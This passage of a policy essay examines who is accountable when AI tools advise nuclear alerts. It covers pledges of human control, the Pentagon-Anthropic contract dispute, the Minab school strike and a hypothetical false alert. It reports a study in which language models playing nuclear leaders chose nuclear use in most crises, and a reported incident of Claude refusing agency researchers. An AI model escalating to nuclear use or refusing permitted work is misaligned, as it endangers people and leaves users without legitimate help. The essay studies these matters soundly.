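This suggests a sensible division of responsibility. The vendor and the testers should answer for the detector's two error rates, which they can measure and are supposed to disclose, and the commander should answer for the prior probability of an attack, which depends on intelligence and politics that the vendor knows nothing about. A commander is at fault if the detector meets its specification and he treats an alarm on a quiet day as near-certain proof of attack. But if the true rate of false alarms is ten times what the vendor promised, an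 alarm in the crisis has only about a 50 percent chance of being real, and a commander who relied on the promised rate has a good excuse.

Both numbers are hard to establish in practice. One false alarm in 100,000 days is one in 274 years. Ten years of service without a false alarm would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate was no worse than about one in 1,200 days. At that rate, an alarm in the crisis would mean about an 11 percent chance of attack instead of 91 percent. Testers would therefore have to rely on simulations, which cover only the situations someone thought to simulate. Stengel has said that whenever a country changes its weapons, Northrop Grumman must add them to the filter's training. Until it does, the measured error rates may not apply.

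The prior probability of an attack is even less certain, because no nuclear state has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles and there is no data to calculate it from. Two careful officers' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. An inquiry could still ask a commander what he had assumed and why, but only if he had recorded it before the alarm.

A confidence score can also make it unclear who is responsible for what. If the tool reports 91 percent, that figure may already reflect the crisis, perhaps through intelligence reports of the kind the Defense Innovation Unit wants to include. A commander who then raised the figure because of the crisis would be counting the same evidence twice. Or the developers might have trained the tool on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, giving it a prior of 50 percent for an attack. With that prior, our detector would report every alarm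 as more than 99.99 percent certain, even in the quiet period. In both cases the vendor has chosen a prior for the commander and should have to disclose that.

The calculation also shows why a second sensor is valuable. Assume that a radar has the same error rates as the first detector and fails for unrelated reasons. If the first detector gives an alarm in the crisis and the radar shows nothing, the chance of attack falls from 91 percent to about 9 percent. With the same readings in the quiet period, it falls to about 0.1 percent. The officer gains nothing from comparing the tool's conclusion with the radar data if the tool has already used that data.

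An alert can be justified even when an attack is unlikely. A president who launched missiles on a 9 percent chance of attack would be reckless, but a commander who ordered bomber crews to start their engines might be acting reasonably, since unprepared bombers would be lost if the attack were real. The alert is justified if the protection is worth the risk of provoking the other side. If an inquiry later found that the threat had never existed, that would not show that the officer decided badly.

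### What experiments can and cannot show about officers

The probability example assumes that officers weigh an alarm as evidence, but experiments on automation bias suggest that many people do not. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran what is probably the largest such experiment with a military theme, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered advice from an AI or a human analyst and let them change their answers.

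In the experiment, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course might make automation bias worse, which is a problem for any plan that relies on training. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, whereas a warning crew has practised its task for years, works as a team and knows its mistakes could be disastrous. The experiment cannot show whether that experience protects a crew from automation bias or makes it more confident in a familiar machine.

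In *Out of the Loop*, Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) presented British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public with a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia and makes nuclear threats. Threats that relied on an automated launch system could be more credible than other threats and make people more willing to back down. This suggests that a government might have a reason to give up some human control deliberately, to look resolute. The finding has little bearing on warning crews, because the participants were judging an adversary's threat and had no alarm to check.

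In a 2026 King's College London study, Kenneth Payne had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 simulated crises. The models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, according to AI Frontiers. This is a good reason not to let such a model recommend nuclear options without close scrutiny. But the models were playing leaders rather than advising them, and they did not interpret sensor data. The study also had no human participants, so it does not show how often an officer would have accepted the models' advice.

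AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would not defer to a machine, because they have too much confidence in their own judgement and voters would punish them for it. It notes that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time. The argument is plausible for a president deciding on a launch, but much less reassuring about a duty officer, who is not a politician and may have instructions to act on whatever the system reports.

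Most experiments on blame study civilian settings. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor who receives a treatment recommendation from an AI. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every story. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently if he had accepted the advice. When it recommended unusual care, they did not show the same leniency to a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

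At a warning post, standard care would be to pass on the alarm, so an officer who did so on a machine's advice could expect the most sympathy, much as Petrov believed. The comparison is loose because the participants acted as jurors in a civil case, whereas an officer's judges would probably be other officers, who would have access to technical evidence and perhaps an interest in protecting the service.

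In *Intelligence Brings Responsibility* (2023), Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy compared an AI-powered warning system in cars with a mechanical one. Participants gave the AI system a share of the responsibility but gave none to the mechanical one, even though they regarded both as mere tools. They also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when he did not. If people judged a false nuclear alert in the same way, they might hold the software partly responsible, although it cannot explain itself to an inquiry or be punished. The study does not show how much of that responsibility people would shift to the vendor or testers if they knew who had built and approved the software.

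## The promise of human control over nuclear use and what it leaves out

Since 2022 several nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. Most of these promises concern the decision to launch. If an officer raised readiness on an AI tool's advice, that would probably not break any of them, because a person would have made the change.

The wording of the promise varies, however, and some versions could cover the warnings and assessments that lead to an alert. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), collects most of the official texts up to that year. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear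 command. Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* follows the drafts at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons.

| Text | What people must control | Could it cover an alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper by the United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | Perhaps, through the warning that leads to it |
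| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Perhaps, in the same way |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | "Command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | Probably |
| Draft for the NPT conference, 2026 | Nuclear weapon systems, "at all times" | Probably, but negotiators dropped it |

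### What "informing" might cover

The promise of human control entered the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, as a minor addition. In 2021 a national commission led by former Google head Eric Schmidt recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, then a White House official, suggested saying so publicly. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalled that Pentagon staff found the idea "weird", and that it "slipped into the review" almost because they had bigger things to worry about.

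McGuire takes the limit to cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which he thinks has to stay with the president. He called the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely useful in early warning and detection.

The published sentence goes further, promising a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Executing" covers sending the order and carrying it out. "Informing" covers whatever the president needs to know beforehand, which in an attack warning means the satellite and radar data, NORAD's assessment and the conferences that follow. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) supports this broader interpretation. It explains that, historically, humans in the loop checked and analysed what the warning systems reported and dealt with technical faults, as well as deciding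 whether to launch.

Taken literally, though, the promise is hard to keep. If Northrop Grumman's filter for false missile tracks discarded the track of a real missile, the president might never hear of it, so the filter's work looks critical to informing him. But if a person had to approve every discarded track, the filter would be of little use. The Pentagon presumably means that a person must be involved at some point between the software and the president. The promise does not specify at what point, or which actions count as critical.

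The word "informing" gives alerts some indirect protection. NORAD's assessment serves both the commander who decides whether to start bomber engines and the president who decides whether to launch, so keeping a person in that assessment helps with both decisions. The promise would not cover a separate tool that monitored a political crisis and recommended a readiness level to a combatant commander, because no president would yet be deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Even where the promise applies, the protection is limited. In June 1980 a person gave every order that moved the bomber crews, so both of that month's false alerts would have met the promise.

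The working paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted to the NPT's review conference in 2022 has similar wording. It was public three months before the American posture review, although Pranay Vaddi, who later ran arms control policy on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Britain and France had adopted their versions after the American one. The paper's wording may be slightly broader, since raising readiness could arguably count as a decision "concerning" the use of nuclear weapons, but the three governments probably did not have alerts in mind.

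### The statement with China, and American law

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, their statement did not mention human involvement in "informing" that decision. An AI system could recommend or even order a higher readiness level without contradicting their statement.

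Vaddi described the statement as simpler and narrower than the American promise. "I wouldn't call it an agreement", he said, because the two governments had only included the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. He still counted it as a success, and McGuire pointed out that Chinese officials rarely say anything about nuclear policy. But Christopher Ford, who ran the State Department's arms control work in 2020, calls the statement "low-hanging fruit" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), since national leaders are unlikely to hand a computer their most important power.

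Ford mentions one exception, a system called Perimeter that the Soviet Union built, apparently to launch its remaining missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff. As far as he knows, Russia still has it in service. Perimeter was meant for a war that had already started, so it has little to do with false alerts in peacetime.

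In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A new administration can replace a posture review more easily than it can drop a law. But this provision mainly protects the execution of a launch order, and the error behind a false alert occurs much earlier. A 2023 bill to prohibit spending on using autonomous systems to launch nuclear weapons also dealt only with the launch.

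The Biden administration reaffirmed the posture review's commitment to human control over nuclear use in October 2024, in its wider policy on AI in national security. The Trump administration has opposed new texts on military AI at the United Nations, which is the clearest evidence of its approach.

### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mexico and other countries had proposed it, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The United Nations lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

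The resolution's first paragraph is the broadest of the adopted texts in the table. In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, whether or not a launch is under discussion. Orders to raise readiness travel through that system, so an alert started by software alone would clearly violate the demand.

The demand for human control covers more of the warning system in some countries than in others. According to Su and colleagues, the American definition of NC3 includes situational awareness and planning, whereas in China the term refers mainly to software for command and control. Two governments could therefore accept the same wording but apply it to different parts of the system.

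In the second paragraph, the Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that their systems will stay under human control and will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also invited them to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies. A published policy would be more useful than another declaration because, after a false alert, outsiders could compare it with what happened. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the governments whose policies matter most voted against this one.

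A country could vote against the resolution and still support human control. Britain and France opposed the text even though the Assembly took note of their promise in the preamble. They may have opposed it because the demand covers the entire system, which is more than either government had promised. The American vote is also ambiguous. The United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its delegation as objecting to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. That objection was to the general resolution, so it is only indirect evidence of why the United States opposed the nuclear one.

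The Assembly put AI in nuclear command back on its agenda for the session that began in September 2026. The American delegation said that autumn that the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. On 19 October, India's representative, Manish Tewari, told the disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reported. A year earlier, Su and colleagues had found no clear official Indian position. Tewari's principle, like the US-China statement, covers only the use of nuclear weapons.

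### The failed conference of 2026

The NPT review conference might have produced a promise accepted by all five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. At one stage, its draft documents called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". The words "at all times" would have been useful for the alert decision because they do not limit the promise to the moment of launch.

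According to Elbahtimy, the conference's president replaced the passage on AI in the next draft with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in earlier drafts. Conference documents need consensus, so a single objection can be enough to remove a passage.

Despite the concession, the president decided after four versions not to put the document forward for adoption, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* notes that this was the third review conference in a row to fail. The delegates also disagreed on many other subjects, so agreement on AI would probably not have saved the conference.

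Members of the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons were freer to agree. On 4 December 2026, at that treaty's first review conference, its 75 members called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They specifically warned about AI in "early warning systems", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

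### Russia, China and the states without nuclear weapons

Russia has not taken a clear official position on AI in nuclear command, according to Su and colleagues, but one of its senior officers has come close. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, who commands the land-based missile force, said that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because even AI for routine tasks was not yet fully understood. Better technology might remove that objection. In talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have refused to discuss "meaningful" control or degrees of human involvement, so Russia is unlikely to accept rules on how much time or information a warning officer needs.

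China went further in 2024 by joining the American statement, but it has not endorsed the broader wording. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the General Assembly resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

Chinese specialists have discussed the problem more openly than their government. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar of internet governance, who worries that if nuclear control systems use opaque AI, people will doubt its decisions in an emergency. Others warn that AI could make it harder to hold anyone accountable. These individual experts' views do not establish what China's warning crews must do.

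States without nuclear weapons tend to worry about the steps before a launch. A group that includes Austria has warned of "error and fast-tracked escalation", and the Stockholm Initiative has warned of misinterpretation caused by design flaws and biased data. So the broadest wording on human control has its strongest support among governments that have no nuclear forces.

Some of these governments also distrust the promise itself. The United States wanted a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in its 2023 political declaration on military AI, but dropped it when seeking other countries' support. In closed meetings, officials from non-nuclear states had said that such a sentence might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. This concern is reasonable for a launch but much weaker for an alert, because a rule that an officer must be able to question a warning would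 not endorse nuclear war.

### Who answers

None of the promises identifies who is accountable if the person in the loop makes a mistake. The word "accountability" appears once in the General Assembly's resolution, in a passage on how AI might help with nuclear disarmament. The posture review's promise that a human will be present is compatible with blaming that human for everything or blaming no one.

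Su and colleagues identify a more basic gap. Governments broadly agree that people should keep control of nuclear decisions, but they "have yet to clearly define which specific actions must remain under human oversight" or agree on what "human control" or "human in the loop" means. An inquiry cannot easily find that someone neglected a duty if nobody has specified which actions the duty covers. After a false alert, a commander could say that the promise applied only to launches, and the technical staff could say that their software was not "critical".

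Some nuclear-armed governments have been more precise about conventional weapons. In January 2025 the French defence ministry's ethics committee published an opinion on AI in the armed forces, and one of its main principles was "clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution". The chain has to be clear whatever functions the AI performs, so a commander could not claim that no one was responsible for what the software did. The opinion covers military AI generally and does not specifically address nuclear forces.

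The French principle would determine which officer has to explain an alert order. It would be less helpful in determining who is accountable for the AI tool, because "command, control and execution" describes the work of commanders and operators better than that of testers or vendors. France would have to extend accountability to the people who chose and approved the system.

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan called for each country to have an "effective oversight, investigative and redressal mechanism", which would help after the event. This proposal comes closest to accountability in the strict sense, but like the French opinion, it was not written for nuclear command.

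The same UN talks have produced a more detailed account of what a person needs. A 2024 UN report summarised governments' view that operators should have enough information about a weapon and its surroundings, and be able to exercise judgement, set limits and switch the weapon off. Official promises about nuclear weapons are less specific. Even the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues regard as a lower standard than its nuclear promise, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

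### A useful first step, or an illusion of safety

Supporters of human control can point to how quickly the idea has spread. Pentagon staff thought it strange in 2021, but the presidents of the United States and China affirmed it together in 2024, and India had accepted it by 2026. Su and colleagues think the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT already treat human control as an implicit norm. McGuire sees value in a clear line in a field that has very few. The General Assembly's resolution has no legal force, but RSIS credits it with creating a platform for further talks about the human role in nuclear command.

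Even a promise that is easy to make can be useful. If a future government wanted to automate its launch decision, its officers could cite the promise when objecting. The US-China statement also gives each side a basis for asking the other about systems that seem to break it, though the answers would be very hard to verify.

Critics usually object to treating the promise as sufficient, not to the promise itself. Su and colleagues quote two analysts, Saltini and Pan, who argue that such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and a system of governance behind them. The Arms Control Association called the human in the loop a starting point that leaves several dangers in decision support unaddressed. Two years later, its *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called for operational safeguards to put the principle into practice.

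The critics are right about alerts, as the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan shows. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of which hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The year before, Pakistan had endorsed an international document on military AI that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. If its officers had been using an AI tool to identify the warhead, Pakistan could have kept its promise by having one of them press a button, even though nobody could seriously have expected that officer to check the tool's answer in the time available.

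Ford accepts that this can happen. Overwhelmed operators may rely on a machine so heavily that they "essentially cede their judgment to the computer", and a supervisor can do little if he cannot follow what the machine is doing. But he argues that AI tools should be compared with what leaders have now. A president with a few minutes to respond to an attack warning can choose only from a limited set of prepared options. A well-designed tool might help him compare other options and their likely casualties, which would leave more room for human judgement.

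This argument is good for the president but weaker for the officer who decides on an alert. His choice is usually simpler, and the hard part is judging whether the threat is real and how the adversary will react to the preparations. Ford himself doubts that AI can manage escalation, because it depends on the fears, ambitions and moral judgements of the leaders on both sides. An alert is a step in escalation, as the Soviet reaction to Able Archer suggested, so those doubts are also a reason to be wary of AI advice on readiness.

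## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the Minab school strike in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, disagreed over who decides what the military may do with a model. The day after the Pentagon banned the company, an American strike killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, Iran, and investigators reportedly found that over-reliance on AI had contributed. Although neither event was a nuclear alert, both bear on who would be accountable for one, since a vendor claimed a say in how the military used its product and officials had to explain a deadly mistake.

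### What the Pentagon required and what Anthropic refused

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, the type of AI used in chatbots. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using it since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes much of what followed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mainly on facts that neither side disputed.

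In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but still would not let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

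Both restrictions had always been in Anthropic's terms for the military, and the Pentagon had still given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the military had it.

Neither side's terms would have had much effect on a nuclear alert. Raising readiness is lawful, so the Pentagon's clause would allow a tool that recommends it. Anthropic's two restrictions would probably allow such a tool too, because an officer who considers a recommendation and then alerts his forces is not conducting autonomous warfare.

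Other vendors seem to have been more accommodating. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". Three days later OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth's January order implies that the contract includes the "any lawful use" clause, but OpenAI may also have obtained some safeguards. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed on. The memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI accepted, because Amodei was writing about a rival that was making a deal with the Pentagon as it cut ties with his own company. It is therefore unclear how much the two companies' terms differed.

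### The reported exchange about a missile attack

One part of the dispute was closely related to nuclear warning. Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* described a conversation in early December 2025 between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources on the company's side said Anthropic had offered to accommodate missile defence. In a defence official's version, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the hypothetical weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January.

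Michael has since confirmed part of the story under his own name. He said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of its restrictions. According to The Republic, he also said in a podcast that the argument was partly about missile defence. He gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, and said a human operator might not be able to tell what he was shooting at in that time.

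The two sides therefore almost certainly discussed a missile attack, and probably also a telephone call. It is unclear whether Anthropic made the call a firm condition. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions.

Such a call would have worked badly for everyone. An executive with no sensor data and less than 90 seconds would have been less able to judge the threat than any officer on duty. The arrangement would also have been unenforceable, since Anthropic could not stop the military from using a model it already had. An exception written into the contract beforehand would have been much better. Michael's question, though, was about shooting down missiles, and neither man is reported to have discussed using Claude to recommend an alert.

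### The sanctions and the two court rulings

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats seem contradictory, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

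Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

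Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
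| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

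The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, and held that the second law did not require bad intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms.

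Judge Lin had considered what seem to be the same two incidents much less serious. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The complaint about an operation came from a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Her account of what happened is more convincing, but under the more deferential test, a fear can be reasonable even if the incidents behind it were minor.

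On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, in The National Law Review, advises contractors to treat the order as binding for now.

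Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions in the court's findings, and he may have been overstating them.

### Whether a veto brings responsibility with it

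The Pentagon's best argument is that government officials are more accountable for their decisions than a company's chief executive is. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can summon a defense secretary or cut his budget, but neither can dismiss the executive. Michael told Fortune (2026) that a company cannot sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things".

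Writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a tool that the military depends on, because commanders then cannot be sure what they can use it for. This is a serious worry, because people could argue for a long time about what counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", which would be a problem during an operation.

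Anthropic's best argument is about competence. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, but said that some uses were beyond what current AI could do "safely and reliably". The company had trained and tested Claude and knew a good deal about how it failed, so it could warn about those limits without taking over the military's decisions. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

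The argument from competence is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but it also objected that existing law was not written with AI in mind. That objection is a political judgement, and elected officials have a better claim to make it than Anthropic does.

The Pentagon's and Anthropic's positions on autonomous weapons are easier to reconcile than the rhetoric suggests. Officials can have the final say over what is lawful and still be foolish to use a tool against its maker's advice. Changing suppliers would not necessarily solve the problem, because if Claude is no riskier than similar models, a replacement with no restrictions might be just as unreliable.

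The responsibility that comes with a veto depends on when the vendor can use it. If the contract rules out a use from the start, the vendor has to justify that restriction, but the military knows about it and can buy another product for that use. If the vendor must approve each use as it arises, it takes part in the decision. It then shares the blame for a bad operation that it approved, and for the consequences if it refuses or can't be reached. Michael was right to resist that arrangement, if Anthropic really proposed it.

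A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" gives up its say over how officers use the model and should escape most of the blame for their choices. It is still responsible for what it built and for any weakness it knew about but did not disclose. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning supports this. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company had no access to it afterwards. If so, a vendor still influences operations after signing away its veto. This does not settle whether the *Boyle* defence would protect the vendor in court.

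Amodei told Michael by email that Anthropic did not think Claude was safe for lethal autonomous warfare. If the Pentagon had used it for that anyway and the model had failed, the emails might have mattered more than the contract in a later inquiry, because Michael could not have claimed that nobody had warned him. A vendor that accepts the clause without comment leaves no such record. After a false nuclear alert, a written warning like this would move much of the blame from the vendor to the officials who had ignored it.

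### The strike on the school in Minab

The Pentagon's argument depends on officials answering for what they do, and Minab is a discouraging test of that. On 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

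The United States at first denied striking the area, and Trump blamed Iran without evidence. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry then found that American forces were responsible. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* reports that they hit the school with a Tomahawk cruise missile because their targeting information was out of date. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026) claims that American officials knew this within hours, but Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

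AI's role in the strike is much less clear. Bloomberg News reported in October that Pentagon investigators had identified three contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and, in the words of The Straits Times, "an over-reliance on artificial intelligence". The military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and says that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The journalist Steven Levy told WBUR (2026) on 2 March that Claude was one of the tools in use. His statement does not show that Claude was involved in the school strike. The finding as reported does not name a product or explain what anyone relied on AI to do.

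Those missing details would largely determine who was at fault. If the software misidentified the school in an image, its developers and testers would have to explain why. If it repeated an old entry in a target database, the fault would lie with whoever failed to update the entry, and even a perfect model might have recommended the same building. If staff skipped a check because they trusted the software, or because their superiors wanted targets faster than anyone could check them, the commanders who allowed this would bear the most responsibility. Since the imagery was out of date, misidentification by the software seems the least likely explanation.

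If a human made the final decision, that did not protect the school, perhaps because that person saw the same outdated information as the software. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem, but they had about a minute to decide. A Tomahawk strike on a building is normally planned well in advance, so someone probably had time to ask for a recent satellite picture. Time pressure would therefore be a much weaker excuse at Minab. The same would be true of a nuclear alert that began with a political crisis.

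Nobody seems to have publicly answered for the strike. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members who had taken part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By October their report had been almost complete for several months, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. It had announced no compensation for the families, and no discipline of any officer, analyst or contractor has become public. Trump said in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." By comparison, the Pentagon released its findings about seven weeks after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988.

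Congress has tried to get an explanation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful", and a House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it. The deadline is weak because the 30 days would not begin while officials say the investigation is unfinished.

The delay weakens the argument that officials should have sole control over military AI because they answer for the results, but it does little to support giving a vendor a veto. Anthropic's two restrictions would not have prevented the strike if a person approved the target, and the families would have found it no easier to hold an Anthropic executive to account.

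A false nuclear alert that harmed no one would probably get even less scrutiny, because there would be no survivors or bereaved parents to tell reporters what happened.

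## A worked case: an AI tool recommends a higher readiness level and is wrong

This section uses a hypothetical case so that the facts are fixed and only responsibility is in question. In the real cases, the facts are often incomplete or disputed, so it is hard to tell whether people disagree about what happened or about who should answer for it.

### The hypothetical alert

On a night with no political crisis, a fusion tool at an American command post combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment. It reports a 9 percent chance that a missile attack has begun. Even with a very good detector, an alarm at such a quiet time means only about that high a chance of a real attack. The tool also recommends raising the bomber force by one readiness level.

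The watch officer sees the figure and the recommendation but not the data behind them. He has three minutes and passes both on without comment. The commander, a four-star general, asks whether the radars have seen anything. The officer answers that the tool takes radar into account. This is true but misleading, because the object is still out of radar range and the tool has no radar data. The general accepts the recommendation. Crews start their engines and begin moving bombers to other airfields.

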